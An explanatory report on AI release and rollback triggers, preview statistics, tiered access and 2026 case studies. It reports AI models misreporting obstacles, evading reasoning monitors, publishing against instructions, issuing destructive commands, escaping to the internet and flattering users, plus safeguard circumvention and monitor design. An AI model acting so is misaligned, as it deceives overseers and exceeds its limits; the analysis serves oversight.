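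These corrections depend on people noticing the mistakes. The developer of a model above the cutoff knows that it has to notify the Commission. A developer below the cutoff must also do so if its model has high impact capabilities, but it has to recognise those capabilities without a numerical test. It has little reason to check carefully, and the Commission may not learn about the model until many people are using it.

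*Recital 111* defines high impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model could therefore stop meeting this definition because competitors have overtaken it, even though it could help an attacker as much as before. The definition is useful for identifying frontier models, but a release trigger also has to deal with older models that remain dangerous.

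A developer whose model the Commission has designated may ask for a reassessment after six months if it gives objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. The waiting period keeps developers from repeatedly arguing the same case. But if the Commission has misclassified a model, six months is a large part of the time it will be on the market.

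Officials still have to use judgement when the law sets a numerical threshold. The European Commission has published guidelines on how it applies these provisions, but its *General FAQ* says that the guidelines are not binding and that a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

The Commission is also responsible for changing the cutoff when technological progress makes this necessary, for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. It can add benchmarks and other indicators. In the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the cutoff was still 10^25.

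## Widening access and what a limited release can show

A developer can use each stage of a release to gather evidence for the next. How much a period without incidents proves depends mostly on how many sessions it covers and who the users are.

### What a clean preview rules out

Suppose a preview runs for 10,000 sessions without an incident. The true incident rate may be zero, or it may be low enough that the company simply got lucky. If every session has the same small probability p of an incident, and sessions don't affect one another, the probability of seeing none in n sessions is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

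p ≈ 3/n.

If a preview of 10,000 sessions has no incidents, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is 3 in 10,000, because at any higher rate a preview without incidents would happen less than 5% of the time. If the company then opens the model to the public and people run 10 million sessions, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce 3,000 incidents.

The true rate may be far lower. The preview's chance of revealing a problem varies with it as follows:

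| True incident rate | Chance of at least one incident in 10,000 sessions | Expected incidents in 10 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 10 |

A small preview reliably finds common faults, such as a filter that blocks ordinary chemistry homework, but will almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million incident. Missing it is acceptable if the incident is a rude answer, but not if it is a successful attack on a power grid. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a company would need 3 million sessions without an incident, which is too many for a limited release.

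The size of the next step matters too. After n sessions without an incident, the upper bound for a stage with k times as many sessions is about 3k incidents, whatever n is. Going straight from 10,000 sessions to 10 million therefore gives an upper bound of about 3,000 incidents. If the company instead multiplies the number of sessions by ten at each stage, the upper bound is about 30 per stage, and the company can stop after the first one or two incidents. This advantage disappears if incidents come to light slowly, for example because a victim discovers a break-in months later.

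Monitoring also misses some incidents. If the company notices only one in ten, a preview of 10,000 sessions with no detected incidents could still have a true rate as high as 3 in 1,000, ten times the earlier bound. Before a company counts sessions without detected incidents as evidence of safety, it should have staff stage some misuse and measure how often the monitoring detects it.

### Vetted users and the public

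A limited release is not a random sample of future use, although the formula treats it as one. Suppose 20 customers each run 500 of the 10,000 sessions. If misuse depends mainly on whether a customer employs someone with bad intentions, the developer has 20 independent observations rather than 10,000. The upper bound on the share of customers who would misuse the model is then about 14%.

Vetted partners also have contracts and reputations to protect, and the developer picked them because it trusted them, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how the public will behave. They may even be using a different version of the product. When a developer relaxes its filters for security firms, for example, their use doesn't test the filters that the public will face.

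Deliberate misuse is especially hard to estimate because it doesn't occur at a steady rate. A criminal who gets early access may use the model sparingly to avoid losing access, or wait for the public launch and hide among millions of users. Once someone posts a way around the filters, thousands of people can copy it the same day, and developers can't predict the rate of misuse after the post from sessions before it.

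Limited releases are better suited to measuring how often safeguards block legitimate use. If filters wrongly block 200 of 10,000 legitimate sessions, the company knows the error rate for this kind of use is about 2%, and it can examine the 200 cases to find out why. Partners can also use the time to repair flaws that the model finds in their software. These repairs make the public release safer even if the company learns nothing about misuse from the preview.

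### Checking the data repeatedly

Companies rarely wait until the end of a preview to look at the data. Suppose a company compares the misuse rate in a preview with the rate for its previous model, and will narrow access if the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. If people misuse both models equally often, a single comparison at the end has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If the company checks repeatedly as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14% with five checks and about 25% with 20.

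Five checks on entirely separate data would give 23%. The figure here is lower because each check reuses the earlier sessions, so the results tend to agree.

The usual correction is to require stronger evidence at each check. With five evenly spaced checks, a significance level of about 1.6% per check keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. But the company then reacts more slowly to a real increase. If the misuse could do serious damage, the company may reasonably accept more false alarms instead, particularly if its first response is only to investigate.

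Repeated checks are more dangerous when passing one leads to wider access. Suppose a model averages two incidents a week and the company will widen access after any week without one. Each week has a 14% chance of passing without an incident, so there is a 69% chance that the company will widen access within eight weeks even though nothing has improved. To avoid this, the company should fix the observation period in advance. If the model fails, the company should change the model or its safeguards before starting a new observation period.

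### Restrictions and releases in 2026

When developers explained their release decisions in 2026, they mostly cited tests, safeguards and government requests, not incident counts from a preview.

| Model | Trigger | Restriction | What led to the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Anthropic's judgement of its hacking ability | No public access | New versions with different safeguards |
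| GPT-5.5 (April) | OpenAI's High threshold for hacking | Safeguards required before deployment | OpenAI's judgement of the safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | A request from the US government | About 20 customers | OpenAI expected wider release within weeks, while talks with the government continued |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking | Full hacking ability for selected testers only | OpenAI's judgement of the safeguards |
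| GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Concerns about unauthorised behaviour | No release | A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Gemini 4 Argon (September) | Google's safety concerns | A limited group of users | Unclear |

#### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview although no threshold required it to. Version 3.0 of its policy, published on 24 February 2026 according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, had dropped hacking as a category. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic continued to evaluate hacking ability, but its policy did not commit it to respond with safeguards.

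Anthropic warned that Mythos was adept at finding software flaws, an ability that malicious hackers could exploit, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times (2026). *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of Anthropic, cites an October statement by Amodei that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

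This is good evidence that judgement is valuable, since a company that followed only its written thresholds could have released the model. But the policy would not have stopped a less cautious management from releasing it.

OpenAI, which did have a threshold, released GPT-5.5 in the same month. It had been using its High level for hacking since February, when it first deployed a model that it treated as High. Its framework prohibits deploying such a model until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. This requires safeguards but not a smaller audience.

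The results of the simulated network attack do not by themselves justify treating the two models so differently. The models had the same average score. One completed the attack in six of ten attempts and the other in two, but if they were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 17% of the time. The counts also apply only to the versions the testers received. Developers often keep training a model after sending out a copy, so a result for an early version may understate what the released model can do.

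In June, Anthropic released a successor to Mythos Preview in two versions built on the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had some of the safeguards lifted, according to TechCentral. A government order soon took both offline. Anthropic had widened access by changing the safeguards around the model, so it didn't need evidence that the model was harmless without them.

#### GPT-5.6 Sol

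The phrase "below the threshold" can be misleading, as the case of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. When OpenAI restricted the model in June, it said that Sol did not cross its risk threshold, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) later specified that Sol had been at High, so the threshold it had not crossed was Critical. Sol still needed safeguards against hacking under OpenAI's classification.

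OpenAI also gave its own reasons for a phased release. It considered Sol better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, but acknowledged that Sol could pose unforeseen risks, especially if people combined it with other tools.

Accounts differ on who chose the first customers. The Associated Press reports that the Trump administration approved about 20 of them, while TechCentral reports that OpenAI vetted the partners and shared their details with the authorities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", which suggests that officials did more than receive those details.

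OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step towards broader availability "in the coming weeks". In the meantime, it promised to do further testing and to work with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. This gave an expected date and a plan for negotiations, but no condition that an outsider could check. The customers were also too few to reveal much about misuse by the public. Twenty carefully chosen organisations could find faults in the product, but even if none of them misused it, the 14% upper bound calculated above would remain.

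#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's first restrictions on Astra applied to its own staff. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that the model had Critical hacking ability, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Its framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI therefore paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place.

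OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had already begun to monitor all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) in which models at least as capable as Sol used tools. After the August finding, OpenAI extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

The monitoring includes a trigger that combines judgement with a fixed deadline. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. The teams judge whether the alert is false, and if they cannot establish this conclusively within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

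On 1 September OpenAI replaced "cannot rule out" with a firm designation. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on this test and, while taking it, found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

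Experts also tested Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra built one attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. One of the two ways to reach the Critical threshold involves attacks on "many" such systems, so OpenAI still had to judge whether these results were enough.

A Critical designation did not mean that the public had to go without Astra. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, and published the launch system card on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. The decision relied heavily on two comparisons with Sol:

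| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of prohibited hacking requests designed to get around safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attempts to break into surrounding systems instead of solving the assigned task | 56% of tests | None |

A refusal rate of 91.5% is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of at least one answer. Preventing misuse therefore depends heavily on the separate filters and on how quickly OpenAI notices repeated attempts.

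Finding no break-in attempts calls for the same caution as a preview that found no problems. Zero attempts in 100 tests would still leave an upper bound of 3% on the attempt rate. At that rate, a model would make 30,000 attempts over a million similar tasks. OpenAI ran these tests without its normal safeguards against hacking, so the results measure how the model behaves without them, not how often an attempt would succeed in ordinary use.

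OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on simulated deployment with internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding tool. This is a useful way to learn from internal use before giving outsiders access. But OpenAI's staff are also a select group, so the forecast is most informative about users whose work resembles theirs.

### Tiers of trusted access

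Once OpenAI had decided to release Astra, it still had to decide which users would get its full hacking ability. It set different limits for different users:

| Users | Access to Astra's hacking ability |
|---|---|
| Accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk | Astra refuses a wider range of requests, and monitoring covers more of the account's history |
| Ordinary users | Astra has the standard refusals, filters and monitoring |
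| Customers in Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work | Advanced capabilities, some time after launch |
| A small group of "alpha testers" | Advanced capabilities at launch |

OpenAI thus uses tiers both to give selected organisations more access and to reduce access for accounts it assesses as risky. The trigger is a judgement about the user, and a company with millions of accounts has to automate much of that judgement.

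Alpha testers get access first, and Daybreak Blue then extends advanced access to more defenders. OpenAI expected the safeguards to hinder more legitimate work at launch than it ultimately intended, and planned to adjust them and expand access over time. Starting with strict safeguards makes sense because a company can easily relax a filter later, but can't take back a working attack that the filter let through.

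The tiers also make the evidence harder to interpret. OpenAI's published test results for Astra's ability to build attacks reflect the access that Daybreak Blue customers have, not the public's. The public version could be considerably less dangerous, but only if its filters work. Experience with alpha testers won't show whether they do, because the testers have permission to do what the filters are supposed to prevent.

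Even vetting that rejects most malicious applicants can leave a trusted tier with a higher share of malicious users than the public, because the tier's greater capabilities attract the people whom the company most wants to exclude. Suppose 1 in 10,000 members of the public wants to misuse a model, but 1 in 100 applicants for the trusted tier does. The vetting rejects 95% of the malicious applicants and accepts 80% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 applicants, it admits 5 malicious and 7,920 honest ones, so the share of malicious users in the tier is more than six times the share among the public.

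The tier may still be worthwhile, since the 7,920 honest users could prevent far more damage than the other five cause. But a company can't relax its monitoring just because users have passed a check. It should also measure and report how many impostors get through, for example by asking an outside firm to submit false applications.

OpenAI has commercial reasons to expand these tiers. Fortune (2026) reports that the company sees sales of defensive security tools as a critical source of revenue. At launch, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced features to a handful of partners. Each new partner will probably bring in money immediately, while the added risk is much harder to see.

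### Comparing a new model with the last one

OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, which was not the reason for restricting Astra earlier in the summer. Filters on users' requests help against malicious customers, but they may not stop a model from exceeding its instructions while it works for an honest customer.

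Fifty days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that it performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market, on most alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends). It was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. It was also OpenAI's first public model to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

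Comparing a new model with the previous one spares the company from deciding how much misbehaviour is acceptable in absolute terms. If the public already has a model that misbehaves, a replacement that does so equally often may add little risk. However, if the tests are small, the two models can appear similar even when the new one is worse.

Suppose the old model breaks its instructions in 10 of 200 tests and the new one in 15 of 200. A difference this small could easily arise by chance, so the company could call the models similar, even though the observed rate has risen by half. Testers would need about 1,500 tests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true increase from 5% to 7.5%.

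A better trigger would set the largest deterioration the company will accept and require tests to rule out anything worse. With a limit of one percentage point, the result of 15 in 200 would block the release, because it leaves much larger increases possible. This puts the burden of proof on the company. Measuring against a fixed reference, as with the baselines for uplift, would keep small deteriorations from accumulating unnoticed.

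Models with equal test scores may still pose different risks. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and the models will also take on harder tasks, so he regards similar scores as a sign that developers are losing ground. That seems right for a model that will work longer without supervision, because it will take more actions and so fail more often even if its failure rate per action stays the same.

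Unlike OpenAI with GPT-6.1 Astra, Google gave its new model to a limited group. On 30 September it withheld Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It is unclear what, if anything, has since widened access to Argon. But Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post on a news aggregator.

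Withholding a model can mean less if the company releases a related model that is nearly as capable, because the public then gains most of the withheld model's abilities without any decision about that model. A trigger based on capabilities would cover both models, unlike a promise about one named product.

### Anthropic's hold on new releases

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. The company had also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). It had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

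The hold on releases is easy to confuse with the delay in training Anthropic's next model, which Amodei announced in the same essay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) led with the release, while *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) led with the training. The hold and the delay have different conditions. The possible extension beyond January, mentioned in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), applies only to the training delay, so January is not a deadline for ending the hold on releases.

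That hold is supposed to last until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse. Tech Trenches reports that its misuse classifiers, programs that flag suspicious requests or accounts, have to improve. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports more generally that the safeguards are not strong enough. Neither account gives a test, cutoff or date for ending the hold.

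Such a condition would be fairly easy to write. Anthropic could promise to resume releases once its classifiers miss fewer than 1% of harmful requests written by outside testers. To show this with 95% confidence, the testers would need about 300 requests with no misses, or about 470 with one miss. They would have to disguise the requests in varied ways, since 300 versions of the same trick would provide little more evidence than a single test.

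A classifier that flagged every request would also pass, so the condition would need a limit on false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10 million sessions involve misuse. A classifier that catches 99% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other sessions produces 99 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so about one flag in a hundred would be real. If Anthropic cut the false alarms to 0.01% of sessions, about one flag in eleven would be real, and with fewer flags to review, reviewers could examine each one more carefully.

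Anthropic could measure both rates during the hold. Its existing models remain in use, so it could run new classifiers on their traffic and record what they flag without blocking anyone. This would test the classifiers on real users, including some who try to hide their intentions. It would not reveal misuse that becomes worthwhile only with a more capable model, so a limited release might still be necessary after the classifiers had passed.

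Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify the training delay because they haven't seen the original schedule or the work Anthropic wants to finish. The hold on releases is easier to observe, since anyone can see whether a new model is available, but outsiders don't know which models are ready for release. When Anthropic resumes general releases, outsiders will need to see the classifiers' results from before and after the hold to judge whether the safeguards improved or the company just decided it had waited long enough.

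## Restricting and rolling back a released model

A developer can usually delay widening access without making anything worse, but people may be getting hurt while it decides whether to narrow access. The developer can plan a preview and choose what to measure, but after a release it has to work with whatever evidence turns up, and the first sign of trouble may be a newspaper article or a customer's complaint.

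*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives two reasons why such evidence comes late. Testers may miss a danger that appears only when the model meets real users and other systems. A model can also become more dangerous after release, when users find better ways of prompting it or connect it to new tools. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company raises its hourly request limit after a long period of safe use. AI agents that used to stall a few minutes into every hour suddenly become practical, and people start using them for cyberattacks and political destabilisation. The model has not changed, so repeating the original tests might reveal nothing.

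People come to depend on a model after its release, which can make it harder to withdraw. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before anyone had built much on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be more hesitant to withdraw models once many other products rely on them. If emergency services use a model, shutting it down suddenly could cause deaths.

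When an alarm may be false, a company can decide whether to switch a model off during the investigation by comparing the cost of an outage with the expected damage from leaving the model on. Suppose the alarm has a 20% chance of being real, a real problem would do $10 million of damage a day, and an outage costs $1 million a day. If the investigation takes two days, switching the model off costs $2 million, while leaving it on costs an expected $4 million. The company should switch it off, even though the alarm is probably false. If the outage cost $3 million a day, switching the model off would cost $6 million, so the company should leave it on unless it had a milder option. A restriction that cost $500,000 a day and prevented 80% of the damage would reduce the total expected cost to $1.8 million.

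### From tighter limits to a shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues call such responses deployment corrections and sort them into five classes:

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Restrictions on users | Block an account or a group, or keep access only for an approved list |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the requests per hour or the number of users |
| Restrictions on capabilities or features | Filter answers, shorten the text the model can take into account, stop customers from retraining the model |
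| Restrictions on uses | Ban high-stakes applications, cut off web browsing and other tools |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, power off its computers, delete it |

A developer can combine these five classes. It might cap everyone's requests but exempt hospitals, or switch off the model's tools but leave ordinary conversation available. O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to act earlier if they have such options, because they then give up less by taking a precaution. All five classes depend on the developer hosting the model, because it can't recall weights it has published.

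Returning users to an earlier version is often the least disruptive way to withdraw a model completely. It works only if the earlier version doesn't have the same fault. If the company can't tell whether it does, it may have to withdraw several versions at once.

Developers have to make some preparations for restricting or rolling back a model before anything goes wrong. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that they agree on backup systems with customers whose work is critical to safety, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. They also want contracts to allow for emergency restrictions. A company that has guaranteed its customers 99.9% availability can be offline for less than nine hours a year, and it will be under pressure to restore a dangerous model within that time.

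Responding to an incident involves both containment, which keeps the damage from spreading, and remediation, which fixes the cause. Blocking the account of someone who is designing a pathogen contains the incident, but the model may still give the next user the same help. Developers can often contain a problem in minutes, but remediation may require retraining and weeks of tests, so a restriction usually has to last much longer than the emergency that caused it.

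### Automatic stops

An automatic stop narrows access as soon as an indicator reaches its cutoff, without waiting for anyone's decision. Nuclear reactors and stock exchanges have such stops because failures there can spread faster than people can react. O'Brien and colleagues recommend them for AI where a person would be too slow, and where a company wants to ensure it keeps a promise to act at a certain threshold. They would still let people restrict a model when no threshold has been crossed, since no list of thresholds will cover every problem.

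One of their hypothetical cases shows how much depends on the indicator. At one in the morning, a model begins diverting other users' requests to its own purposes, and about 15% of all answers are irrelevant to the question. An hour later, about 30% are. The company automatically shuts the model down for everyone except a few essential customers if users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory.

But people see only about a tenth of the irrelevant answers, because software processes the rest. If the limit is a share of all answers, users can mark at most 1.5% during the first hour, and the stop triggers only when almost a third of the answers are wrong. The company could avoid this by calculating the percentage only from answers that people see, which would put it at 15% in the first hour, five times the limit.

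False alarms are a drawback of strict limits. An automatic stop that checks a model every hour and wrongly fires in one check out of 1,000 would shut the model down about nine times a year. O'Brien and colleagues suggest graded responses, with a low cutoff for mild measures such as stricter filtering and a high one for a shutdown. An automatic stop can also be temporary, to give staff time to investigate. In the invented case, the staff on duty conclude by five in the morning that a hack has occurred and shut the model down completely, although they don't yet know the cause. The chief executive is asleep, but the response plan gives the staff on duty the authority to do this.

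Toyota let any worker on its production line stop it by pulling a cord. Giving many people the power to stop something makes sense if a needless stop does little harm compared with a missed fault. The power to restart can be limited to far fewer people. During the COVID-19 vaccine trials, either the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial after a participant fell ill, but regulators reviewed any recommendation to resume. O'Brien and colleagues report that AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials.

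A company can also define an incident as any event that weakens a claim in its argument for releasing the model. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers set out this argument before deployment in a national security case, a kind of safety case. They would have to notify a government agency of any incident within 24 hours. Under the invented safety case for a chatbot whose filter missed ten harmful requests, discovering that all ten used the same disguise would be an incident even if nobody had misused the model yet. This definition catches problems that no list of harms includes. However, many small events weaken a claim a little, so it is better suited to triggering a report than a shutdown.

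### Different levels for restricting and restoring

Suppose a company restricts a model when incidents reach 5 per 100,000 sessions. It would do better to restore access once the rate is below 2 than as soon as it falls below 5.

One reason is that weekly counts vary by chance. Suppose the true rate is 4 incidents per 100,000 sessions, the company counts incidents over 100,000 sessions each week, and restricting the model does not change the rate. The count will be 5 or more in about 37% of weeks. With a single level of 5 for both restricting and restoring access, the company would change its customers' access about 24 times a year, although the model had not changed.

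If the developer restores access only when the measured rate is below 2 incidents per 100,000 sessions, it needs a week with at most one incident, which happens about 9% of the time at a true rate of 4. The number of changes in access falls to about eight a year, and the model spends roughly 80% of its time under restriction. That is severe for a model whose true rate is below 5, and counting over more sessions would help. With a million sessions a week, the chance of measuring a rate of 5 or more per 100,000 falls from 37% to about 7%.

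The company also has to fix something to reach the lower level. If better safeguards reduce the true rate to 1, each week has a 74% chance of meeting the condition for restoring access. A new restriction would then happen by chance only about once in five years.

Restoring access to a model should also require stronger evidence than restricting it. A company can restrict a model based on the incident rate it has observed, but it should rule out a rate that is too high before restoring access. By the formula for clean previews, the company would need 150,000 sessions without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2 per 100,000, or about 237,000 sessions if there was one incident. O'Brien and colleagues want "an extremely high bar", including tests by outsiders, for restoring access to any model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure.

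But the company can't collect these sessions if it has switched the model off. An unused model has no incidents, so it would meet a carelessly written condition within a week. Even a partial restriction distorts the count, because the remaining users are probably the most trusted. The company therefore needs other evidence, for example from testers who try to reproduce the problem, or from replaying recorded sessions with new safeguards in place.

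### Four restrictions

Developers and governments have mostly restricted models without using such levels. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 differ in what prompted the restriction, who decided on it and how fast they acted.

| Case | Trigger | Decider | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update (April 2025) | Feedback from users and internal signals | OpenAI | About two days to the first fix, three to the start of the rollback |
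| Long-horizon model (disclosed July 2026) | Unwanted actions during internal use | OpenAI | Not disclosed |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | The government's national security concern | US Commerce Department | Anthropic cut access on the day of the order |
| OpenAI's most capable models (September 2026) | A model in training reached the internet | OpenAI | 18 minutes to human review, up to five days to a wider pause |

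#### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that such behaviour can endanger people's mental health. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

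The update had passed its automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company went with the good metrics over what it called the "subjective flags" of a few people.

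The metrics may have had the same weakness as the training. The update rewarded the model partly for answers that users had given a thumbs-up, and OpenAI also looks at such ratings when it tests a new version on a small group. If people like flattery, both the training and the metrics will favour a model that flatters.

By Sunday it was clear to OpenAI that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, a quick fix that removed much of the problem and limited the harm until the previous version was fully restored. It began restoring that version on Monday and did so over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Users lost very little because the previous version still existed.

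OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Someone must now explicitly approve a model's behaviour for each launch, and problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality can block it. OpenAI committed to blocking launches on the basis of qualitative signals even when tests on users look good. It also added sycophancy to its launch tests, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an extra phase in which volunteers try some models early. Judgement can thus stop a model that has passed its metrics, as in the tighten-only design. But these are all conditions for launch, and none specifies when OpenAI would roll a model back.

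#### The long-horizon model

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, OpenAI (2026) describes how it suspended a model that only its staff were using. The company had trained the model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. It was more persistent than earlier models when it met obstacles. In one case it published a result on a public website although its user had told it to report only inside the company. In another it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself.

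OpenAI's tests had not revealed this behaviour, partly because they covered shorter tasks. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. Earlier controls had checked one action at a time, so they could miss a harmful sequence of steps that each looked harmless.

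Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop in its computing environment. The command failed only because it timed out.

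The replay is a sensible test and shows that the safeguards work against known problems, but it favours them because OpenAI used the same kinds of failure to design them. OpenAI reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access several weeks earlier. This is somewhat better evidence because the tasks were new. The company has not disclosed the dates of the pause or the result that the replay had to reach.

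#### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government, not the developer, decided to restrict these two models. On 12 June 2026, days after their release, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

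The order did not cover Americans, but they lost access as well. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A developer can restrict a group's access only if it can identify the group's members, and it has to build the means to do so before a restriction is needed. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers had an alternative.

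The two models came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version for the public, stayed offline. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access the next day.

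Restoring the more powerful model first fits the concern that Anthropic attributes to the government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Such a method matters most when anyone can use the model, and much less when the only users are a few vetted organisations whose version has fewer safeguards anyway. The government's original order fits this concern less well, since an American criminal could use the same method.

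Anthropic disputed the factual basis. It said that the letter gave no details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. In a demonstration Anthropic had seen, the method led to a few minor, known software flaws, which it found other public models could identify without any such method. Anthropic distinguished a narrow method, which works in specific circumstances, from a universal one, which opens up a wide range of hacking abilities and which testers had not found. The company argued that no developer could release a new model if a narrow method were enough to justify a recall.

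Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion had some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, a major backer of Anthropic. He said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). This was his impression, not a survey, and the government may have had evidence that neither he nor Anthropic had seen, so outsiders can't tell whether officials overreacted.

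The end of the restriction does not settle the question either. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. These might have fixed a real weakness, or they might have given both sides a way to end the dispute. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

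Anthropic's distinction between narrow and universal methods would be a reasonable starting point for a written criterion. For a narrow method, the criterion could require the developer to repair the safeguard within a fixed time. For a universal one, it could require the developer to withdraw the model until outside testers can no longer reproduce the method. The government and the developer would still disagree about some cases, but they would be disagreeing about whether a stated condition had been met.

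#### OpenAI's pause in September

In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training reached the live internet despite controls meant to prevent this. A Press Trust of India report, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), dates the incident to 20 September. OpenAI stopped that training run and by 25 September had announced a pause of all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models. An Associated Press report from the same month instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

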